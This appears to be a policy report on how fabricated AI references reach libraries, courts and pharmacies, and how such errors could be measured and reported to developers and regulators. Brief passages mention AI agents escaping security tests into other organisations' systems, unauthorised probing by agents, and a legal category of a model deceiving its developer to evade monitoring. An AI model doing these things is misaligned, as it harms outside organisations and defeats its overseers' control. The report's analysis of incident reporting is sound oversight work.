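Publicity can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one. If a news story about another chatbot brought in 300 more reports of invented archive documents, the ratio for model A would fall from 3.9 to about 0.45 and nobody would flag it. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the reports that may be masking a problem, and checking how the ratio changed over time.

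Analysts who test many combinations will also get false alarms. Twenty models and ten types of error give 200 ratios, and about five would probably pass the confidence interval test by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which hadn't dealt with this problem adequately.

The method works best for rare, serious reactions that are often due to a drug, and less well for common conditions such as heart attacks, which have many other causes. Among AI errors, it would probably work well for invented archive documents, which people seldom make up by accident, and poorly for wrong page numbers. The analyst also needs to know which model each report is about, but lawyers named the tool in fewer than a third of the cases that Pfefferkorn studied.

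### Counting everything at a few sites

A sentinel panel is a fixed group of sites that record every relevant case and the total number of cases they handle. Because it records the total, it can produce a rate, which spontaneous reports can't.

Suppose that panel libraries search thoroughly for every item in 10,000 interlibrary loan requests and find that 3% are fabrications. If the requests were independent of one another, the 95% margin of error would be:

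1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) ≈ 0.33 percentage points

But requests at the same library tend to resemble each other. Students in one class may use the same chatbot, and a medical library gets different requests from a law library. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-library correlation, ρ. If each library contributes m requests, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

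design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 libraries, 200 requests from each and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98. The 10,000 requests therefore give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect, from 0.33 to about 0.75 percentage points, so the panel's estimate ranges from about 2.25% to 3.75%. Even a correlation this small means that the libraries' own rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points.

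Adding libraries therefore reduces the margin more than checking more requests at each one. If the 50 libraries each checked 400 requests, the margin would shrink only from 0.75 to 0.71. If 100 libraries each checked 200, the same total, it would shrink to 0.53.

A panel of 50 libraries could just detect a fall from 3% to 2% between two years, since the margin of error for that difference is about 0.97 percentage points. Keeping the same libraries in both years would probably make the comparison more precise, because lasting differences between libraries would cancel out. The panel would be too small for very rare errors. If it found no fabrications in 10,000 independent requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%.

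Searches that miss real works would also inflate the estimate. If a search finds 98% of real works, as in the earlier illustration, staff would fail to find 194 of the 9,700 real items. Counting these as fabrications would raise the apparent rate from 3% to 4.9%, an increase more than twice as large as the margin of sampling error. The panel could correct for this by searching for a sample of its requests from before ChatGPT and subtracting the share it couldn't find, much as Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline for journal references.

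The panel's 3% is the rate among library requests, not the rate at which any AI system fabricates references. Suppose patrons got 6,000 references from chatbots, found 5,000 of them online and asked the library for the other 1,000. If 300 of those were fabrications, 30% of the chatbot references that reached the library would be fabricated, but only 5% of all the references the chatbots gave. To estimate the chatbots' overall rate, the panel would also have to ask patrons for the references they didn't need help with.

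Libraries that volunteer for a panel may also be unrepresentative. They probably have more staff and more interest in AI than most libraries, and their patrons may have heard more warnings about chatbots.

### Which question each method can answer

A developer may want to know whether a new type of error exists, whether an error is becoming more common, or how common it is:

| Method | New type of error | Trend | Absolute rate |
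|---|---|---|---|
| Reading individual reports | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting odds ratio | Yes, as a reason to read the reports | No | No |
| Separate harm and exposure estimates | No | Yes, if reporting habits stay the same or can be corrected for | Only as good as the weakest estimate |
| Overlapping lists | No | Only for cases that someone recorded | A total of recorded cases, but no failure rate |
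| Sentinel panel | Sometimes, if staff note unexpected errors | Yes | Yes, for requests at similar sites |

A report with enough detail can reveal a new type of error without statistics. The pharmacist who noticed unexplained drugs on two patients' medication lists uncovered a fault that affected hospitals across the United States.

Drug researchers often combine methods. *Safety of lecanemab in real-world patients with Alzheimer’s disease* calculated side-effect rates from patients the researchers followed, and used reporting odds ratios only to look for warning signs in the American database.

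A panel can also show how many errors go unreported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared side effects per 10,000 daily doses in spontaneous reports with those in a study that actively looked for them. Libraries could make the same comparison. If the panel found 300 fabrications per 10,000 requests and similar libraries outside it reported 15, those libraries would be reporting about 5% of the fabrications they received. Forty reports from such libraries would then suggest about 800 fabrications. The percentage would need regular updating, because one prominent news story could change how often librarians report.

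## Where reports go today

An intermediary who reports a fabrication usually tells whoever passed it on. Jessica Waite wrote to the publisher of the paper with 12 nonexistent references, and the court in the Alabama case had its order sent to the state bar. A publisher can correct an article and a bar can discipline a lawyer, but the chatbot's developer can do neither. Writing to the developer therefore takes extra time without helping the patron, reader or client.

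In two of the library cases, only journalists seem to have contacted the developers. Vergano reports that Scientific American approached the companies that own the chatbots after the ICRC warned the public about invented archive references. The Chronicle of Higher Education asked OpenAI for an interview about Chatfield's list. A press office that gets such a request learns that a problem exists, but probably not which prompt and answer an engineer should look at.

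The hospital pharmacist who found wrong drugs on patients' medication lists could report them directly to the software vendor because her hospital was a customer. A library has no such relationship with the company that makes a patron's chatbot.

Developers could learn from these reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the percentage doesn't apply to references. But automated monitoring has a similar gap here, because scanning an answer that lists eight articles doesn't reveal that a librarian opened the journal and found something else on the cited pages.

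### The developers' own forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, which they looked up between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belong to AI developers, and the rest to security organisations, public databases and the OECD. Three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The reporting forms have between seven and 53 fields.

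| Form | Accepts | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (run by HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug programme | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (run by Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" | Safety incidents | 12–15 | 6–9 | No | No |
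| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 | 15 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19 | 7 | Yes | No |

The companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle reports from security researchers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps software makers deal with security weaknesses. MITRE, a nonprofit, catalogs attacks on AI systems through its ATLAS project.

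Three of the four developers' forms are for vulnerabilities, which in security usually means weaknesses an attacker could exploit. An invented journal article doesn't fit that description. Google's programme is narrower still. Google accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and directs complaints about content elsewhere.

OpenAI's "Report Content" form is the closest match. Ordinary users can use it to report content that falls short of expectations or breaks OpenAI's policies. A librarian could reasonably argue that a citation to a nonexistent article falls short of expectations. The survey found no process for sharing these reports with other organisations or making them public. Even where developers coordinate with others, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

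Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, even though looking for flaws is part of their work. A hospital librarian is even less likely to know about them.

Chatbots also tend to have a thumbs-down button under each answer, which the survey doesn't cover. The button is easy to use and shows the developer which answer the complaint is about. But only the person who had the conversation can press it, and a patron who learns a week later that an article doesn't exist has little reason to go back and press it.

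Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that developers create dedicated programmes for reporting flaws, with a published disclosure policy and a way to report anonymously. The proposal addressed outside evaluators, who test AI systems deliberately and can record the model and prompt. Intermediaries come across errors by accident and usually have no record of the model or prompt that produced them.

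### Sending one report to several recipients

Reporting the same flaw to every relevant organisation is a lot of work. Eleven of the 12 systems in the survey have a public form, and together those forms have at least 100 required fields. (The twelfth, the OECD's, is a framework that some governments use to share information.) Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website where a person fills in one form and chooses who should receive it. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total.

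A librarian could use the site to report a single fake reference. The first page has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the nonexistent article "The African American Dream", the librarian would probably answer no to all three, and the site would presumably treat the report as a hazard, something that could lead to an incident.

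The librarian then names the AI system or selects "unknown", describes what happened and picks the kinds of harm involved. Contact details are optional, as are the steps that reproduce the error and a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. Someone with the saved conversation could therefore supply most of the details a developer needs.

FLARE-AI has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. This is useful for fabricated references because one may take up only an afternoon of a librarian's time, while many thousands can damage the scholarly record. Academics pointed out during the consultation that some flaws look minor until they are repeated at scale.

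It is less certain that the report would lead to anything. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based partly on which system the reporter names, so a librarian who selects "unknown" can't rely on it to suggest the right developer. FLARE-AI also doesn't store reports centrally, so if 100 librarians reported fake references from the same chatbot, nobody would see a pattern unless a recipient counted the reports.

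The recipients may not want to count repeated reports of the same error. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised a similar concern in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) and added that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. A recipient that discarded repeats would save time but lose evidence of how widespread the error was.

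FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, universities, security bodies and incident databases. None of the organisations was a library association, court, publisher or pharmacy body. Such an organisation could have told the designers that the person reporting an AI error often never saw the conversation that produced it.

### Who receives FLARE-AI reports

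Longpre and colleagues developed the site with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write that several of these organisations have committed to receiving reports through it, but not all of them necessarily have.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* confirms one connection, to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it justified, arrange for the affected companies to be told about the flaw. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and publish a note about it. That process makes sense for an attack that works on several chatbots but is poorly suited to a made-up article. The AI Incident Database would be a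 more natural place to report one.

FLARE-AI is running, but only as a demonstration. When it was released on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For any other recipient, the site produces a file that the user can download and send. Searches up to December 2026 found no announcement that full delivery had begun.

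### How the Michigan librarians' account became a database entry

The AI Incident Database stores individual documents as "reports" and groups them into "incidents". Report 6848 is WKAR's story of 5 January 2026 about the Michigan librarians. Its page shows no associated incident, whereas the page for Report 2584 links to one about ChatGPT's nonexistent citations. Anyone who counts incidents could therefore miss the Michigan story.

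The story describes how Marcyk checks a reference and how patrons' requests have changed. It doesn't include any invented titles, which chatbots patrons used or when, or an estimate of how many requests the library received. Marcyk's colleagues presumably had some of these details, at least for recent requests. Radio listeners don't need them, so the journalist had no reason to publish them. But a developer can't investigate the error without them, and the database can only store what the journalist wrote.

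Report 2584 is linked to an older incident, *Incident 464* in the AI Incident Database, which is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The incident's page lists four documents. One is a post on the forum Hacker News by someone who had asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists. Another is OpenAI's article about training models to follow instructions.

The database treats later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first incident. Submitting a variant could suit a librarian well, because it doesn't require press coverage and the form has fields for the date, the circumstances, and the system's inputs and outputs. However, the only variant displayed for Incident 464 is placeholder text dated 1 January 2000, so people don't seem to use the option. The Michigan story also couldn't be a variant of this incident, because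 it doesn't attribute the references to ChatGPT.

Grouping cases this way keeps the database readable, but it means a thousand new fake references from ChatGPT could leave the incident count unchanged. There is no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

### How an estimate became an incident

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories automatically and classifies the events they describe. One entry, *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity*, covers Zhao and colleagues' audit of 111 million references. According to its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, researchers "found over 146,000 AI-generated fake citations" that came mainly from language models like ChatGPT and Gemini.

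That figure is an estimate. The audit didn't identify individual fabrications or the models that produced them. Someone who read only the monitor's summary might reasonably ask for the list of fake citations, or conclude that the audit had compared ChatGPT with other chatbots.

The monitor labels the audit an incident rather than a hazard on the grounds that the harm to science has already happened, which is a defensible reading. The AI-generated explanation also mentions violations of intellectual property and fundamental rights, which are hard to justify for references to articles that don't exist.

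According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If a librarian catches a fake reference before anybody cites it, the case could therefore be an incident under the database's definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's.

The audit's entry covers a whole year of published papers, and the Michigan story covers an unknown number of requests at a few libraries, so counting such entries reveals little. Databases built from news also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harms, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A fabricated reference is usually a diffuse harm, and it normally becomes news only if it appears in a major newspaper, a government report or a study whose headline figure is very large.

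An advantage of the press route is that anyone can read an entry in either database, including people at companies whose models make the same errors. A report sent through a developer's own form may never become public.

### What the law requires developers to report

Four legal duties to report AI incidents could apply to the companies behind chatbots:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Threshold | Applies from |
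|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | January 2026 |
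| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | State authorities | Same as California's | 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. None of the four duties applies to a librarian, editor or pharmacist who merely comes across an error.

### The European Union's two duties

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A fake reference on a student's reading list doesn't lead to any of these.

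Some other fabrications might qualify. If a chatbot's invented dose put a patient in intensive care, the harm to health would plausibly qualify. If a judge in the EU relied on an invented case and denied someone a fair hearing, that could breach their fundamental rights.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include tools meant to help judges research the law but not ordinary chatbots. Providers would have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues write that the Act's reporting duties also cover deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A court or hospital could therefore have to report incidents itself if it had adopted a high-risk tool, but not if a litigant or patient had used a chatbot at home.

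These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, the date used in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in the first group that are already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

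It is less clear whether Article 73's reporting duty already applies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the duty could already apply. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the delayed part, so Article 73 probably doesn't cover any systems yet.

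Article 55 matters more for chatbots, and the delay doesn't affect it. It applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley. The Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

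A provider can only report incidents it knows about. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. If a similar case occurred in Europe and nobody told OpenAI, the company could hardly report it, even if the harm was serious.

The Omnibus also brings some of the reports together at the AI Office. The office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive those companies' serious-incident reports, as Orrick explains. National authorities would normally still supervise products built on another company's model. Before the Omnibus took effect, Mengesha and colleagues pointed out that nobody had a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

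### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
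- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A fabricated reference meets none of these conditions. Even a death from a dose that a chatbot invented would normally fall outside the law, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The same death could count as a serious incident in the EU.

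SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting mechanism must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A librarian could give the date and description but couldn't validly explain why an AI's citation of a nonexistent article qualifies. The required items don't include the model's name or version, although the state may ask for them.

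According to Fisher Phillips, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised reports on these incidents by 1 January 2027. The reports will probably contain few cases because of the threshold, and they won't provide figures on fabricated references.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold because its final version adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version applied to incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When the act takes effect in 2027, developers will have to notify another authority about the same rare events.

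These laws deal with the most severe risks, and a duty to report every wrong citation would overwhelm the authorities. But the thresholds also exclude large numbers of small errors that together do considerable damage. California wouldn't require a developer to report any of the fabricated references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

### Proposals for broader reporting

Three months before SB 53 became law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a broader system of adverse event reporting, similar in principle to the systems for drug side effects, to find out what harm AI does once people are using it. Regulators could act on many of the reports under powers they already have. A medicines or consumer protection agency, for example, might not need a special AI law to investigate dangerous dosing advice.

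In June 2026, US Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill for a central federal database of AI flaws. According to Knight, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would maintain the database and develop standards for reporting. Since the bill concerns flaws, a librarian might not have to show that a fake reference had harmed anyone. NIST would still have to decide whether to accept reports from people who don't know which AI system made the error.

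## What a working reporting structure would need

A librarian who finds a nonexistent article has no obvious place to report it, and whoever receives the report may be unable to act on it. Other industries have had to solve both problems. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine of them in the United States, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and rail. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make:

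- its purpose, which is either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them;
- who submits the reports and who receives them;
- the type of event (safety, security or rights);
- the stage of harm, from a hazard that is merely present, through a situation where it could do damage, to a near miss or actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- whether reporters are named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous;
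- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing information, publishing it, auditing a company or penalising it.

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of the other choices. People are unlikely to volunteer information to a body that may fine them for it, so few systems pursue both, and anyone who wants both may need two systems.

### Three structures compared

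Intermediaries could send spontaneous reports to one shared intake, a law could make reporting compulsory, or a sentinel panel of libraries, courts and pharmacies could record every relevant case. They would probably differ like this:

| | Shared intake | Compulsory reporting | Sentinel panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning, by measuring rates |
| Who submits | Any intermediary | Developers, and professionals who already have a duty to report | Staff at the chosen sites |
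| Who receives | An independent body | A regulator | A research group or professional body |
| Type of event | Mostly safety | Safety, security and rights | One or two precisely defined errors |
| Stage of harm | Any | Mostly actual harm | Mostly near misses |
| Compulsion | None | Law | Agreement with each site |
| Anonymity | Only the recipient knows the reporter | The regulator knows the reporter | Sites known, patrons anonymous |
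| Afterwards | Notice to developers, public lessons | Investigation, possible penalties | Published rates |

The shared intake would require the least work from the people who report. If a form takes five minutes, a library that sends 20 reports a year would spend less than two hours on them. The intake would need its own staff. If each report takes ten minutes to handle, 10,000 reports a year would keep about one person busy full-time. Both times per report are guesses. Reports could describe errors nobody had thought to look for, but their quality would vary, and the intake would miss every fabrication that nobody recognised or reported. For drug side effects, a median of 94% go unreported.

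Taking reports from several professions would fill some of the gaps. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. A bird strike is harder to overlook than a false reference, so no one should expect a reporting system for AI errors to capture anything near 91% of them.

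Legally requiring every library to report every false reference would create far more work than the information is worth. Mandatory reporting makes more sense for developers, who know their own versions and settings, and for pharmacies that already have to report errors. California's pharmacies sent 9,653 error reports in the second half of 2025. Answering an added question about AI on each report would have taken them about 27 hours in total, at ten seconds each, although finding out the answer could take much longer.

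Legal duties can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study in which complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Companies also take advantage of loose wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A developer with a duty to report "fabricated" references might similarly classify most of them as garbled and not report them.

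Compulsory systems also tend to cover only severe harm, so they would miss the false references that librarians catch in time. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to create channels for users to report problems of any severity. Wei and Heim count this as a duty to report AI incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues don't.

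A panel would produce the best data, because its sites would also count requests without errors, but it would take the most staff time at those sites. Suppose each of 50 libraries checks 200 interlibrary loan requests a year. If software matches 180 of them to real works and staff spend 15 minutes on each of the other 20, each library needs five hours a year and the whole panel needs 250. A court would need about 67 hours to check 20 citations in each of 100 randomly chosen briefs, at two minutes per citation, and that would establish only whether the cases exist. Pharmacists would have to ask patients and prescribers whether they had used AI, since a wrong dose looks the same whether or not it came from AI. The panel would miss very rare errors and any that patrons never bring to a library.

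A library panel could begin with AI citations to nonexistent journal articles, the easiest errors to verify, and review its results every month. Medicine has used similar methods. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative began with a few narrowly defined side effects and expanded later. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, another American system, analysts test the data repeatedly as they arrive, which reveals problems sooner.

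### How aviation gets people to report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes how he once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina thought he had permission to enter. He reported the incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

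The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that the space agency NASA would receive the reports, because it expected to learn more if the people reporting could stay anonymous. The FAA still pays for the system. NASA employs retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active and retired pilots to run it, and doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

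The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identities of people in the reports it receives. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

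The FAA can't use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the same violation from someone else, the pilot can use the receipt to prove that they sent a report within ten days. The FAA can still find the pilot at fault but won't impose a fine or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

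NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first (NASA, *ASRS Program Briefing*) and now receives about 100,000 a year (Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA publishes what it learns in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. The newsletter is read more than 1.5 million times a year (NASA, *CALLBACK*, 2026).

A reporting system needs companies to take part as well as an independent body to receive reports. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. They doubt that AI companies would be as cooperative, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical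 details.

### Reporting other people's errors

Accascina reported his own mistake. A librarian who reports a false reference did nothing wrong, and therefore needs different things from the system.

Librarians have little to fear from OpenAI or Google, but an independent recipient for their reports would still be useful. A developer has a commercial interest in keeping complaints private, and its competitors can't learn from reports that only it sees. The recipient could be an existing nonprofit, such as the one behind the AI Incident Database, or several professional bodies together. Gailmard and colleagues recommend extending existing reporting systems where possible. Pharmacists could keep using their usual error forms, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices could pass on any cases that involve AI. Creating new systems instead risks duplication. American cybersecurity has at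 least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, and some of them are duplicates.

Removing names also carries over, although it mainly protects the patron, patient or author.

Protection from penalties is mostly irrelevant to librarians, because a librarian who fails to find an article has broken no rule. It would matter to a pharmacist who dispensed the wrong medicine or a lawyer who filed an invented case. Lawyers may also still have the chatbot conversation, which librarians can only ask patrons for. Feldman found that courts already tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit errors quickly. Courts could also reduce the sanction for a lawyer who provides the prompt, the answer and the product's name within ten days. The FAA's limits would be sensible here too, so that a lawyer who kept filing invented cases couldn't avoid punishment by filling in a form each time.

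Most intermediaries face no penalty for failing to report, so they need another reason to do it. The intake could offer librarians a list of works that other libraries have failed to find, which could save an afternoon's search. Chatbots seldom invent the same reference twice, so the list would mostly help with titles that many people had seen, such as those on the 2025 summer reading list. The intake would have to keep the list out of search engines, because an AI system that searched the web might otherwise find a title there and present it as real.

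### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed an aviation-style system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal came shortly after AI agents escaped from security tests and entered other organisations' systems. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

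SAFE covers security. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report some near misses. They would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish the preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure.

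A chatbot that invents a journal article does none of the three things on the list, so SAFE wouldn't collect the errors that librarians and editors find. But its evidence rules, which would require members to preserve prompts, permissions and records of what the AI agent did, would suit those errors well. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which has access to everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder. Aviation uses flight recorders mainly to investigate accidents, while NASA's system relies on what people write. Investigators of AI errors would want both the librarian's report, which is like a pilot's account, and the developer's log of the conversation, which is like the flight recorder.

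SAFE would give companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Accascina mainly criticises it for having nobody in NASA's role. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could only observe. He also argues that individual reports should be confidential but the lessons public by default. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots report because doing so gives them limited immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies, and asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina called this a "very good point" but said SAFE would at least provide a common record. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September 2026.

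### A short report form

Sidhu and colleagues published a template for AI incident reports with 17 required fields. Reporters can mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, and can send follow-ups under the same number as the first report. Both features are useful for intermediaries. But the template also requires the reporter's name, the model's version and the date the system returned to normal, and a librarian seldom knows the last two. The template seems better suited to a company reporting on its own product.

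A form for intermediaries could have seven required fields. The last column gives sample entries for the student in the earlier example, who asked a free chatbot for recent articles and then requested "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework" through interlibrary loan.

| Field | Possible answers | The student's request |
|---|---|---|
| The false item | Exact copy | The full citation |
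| What is wrong | Doesn't exist; wrong details; doesn't support the claim; wrong fact or dose; unsure | Doesn't exist |
| Where you checked | Free text | The journal issue, WorldCat, the author's publications |
| How it reached you | Person used AI; published or filed document; someone else's list; unknown | Person used AI |
| AI product | Name, with "known" or "estimated"; or "unknown" | The chatbot's name, known |
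| Date of the AI's answer | Date, with "known" or "estimated"; or "unknown" | Monday of last week, estimated |
| What happened | Caught before use; someone relied on it; someone suffered harm | Caught before use |

The optional fields would be the prompt and full answer, the model's version, and an email address for a reply. FLARE-AI, the multi-recipient site, already has a similarly short form, but it doesn't require reporters to say where they checked or how the error reached them. Someone who later has to judge whether the work is really missing needs to know where the reporter checked, and someone who counts errors needs to know how each one reached the reporter.

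NASA has separate reporting forms for air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, and a general form that pilots use. A form for reporting AI errors could likewise replace "where you checked" with "which clinical reference you used" for pharmacists. NASA also lets organisations transfer reports directly from their internal systems. If interlibrary loan software had a cancellation reason for works that appear not to exist, the software could fill in most of the error report when staff selected that reason.

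### One request, from intake to reply

**Intake.** The library cancels the student's request and asks where the reference came from. The student names the chatbot and pastes its answer, which lists eight articles. The librarian adds this to the form and sends it. The intake software numbers the report and returns a receipt. A staff member reads the pasted text and deletes the student's first name, which the chatbot had used in its greeting. Software looks up all eight references, and the staff member searches by hand for those without a match. Five don't seem to exist, and the librarian had checked only one of them.

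**Duplicates.** Two days later, the reference desk at the same library reports the same title, because the student had gone there too. The intake staff merge the reports because the library, title and week match, and they record that two arrived.

A month later, a library in another city reports the same title, from a patron who used a different chatbot with web search on. Two chatbots are unlikely to invent the same full citation independently, so staff look for a common source and find AskAway's online guide, which quotes the title as an example of a fake. The second chatbot had apparently copied it from there. The intake now has three reports of two errors, one an invention and the other a misreading of a web page. If staff had discarded the third report as a duplicate, they would have missed the second error.

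Staff put the first error in a group with 14 others from that month. All came from the same chatbot answering requests for recent articles without a web search. The group gives a count of errors, not a failure rate.

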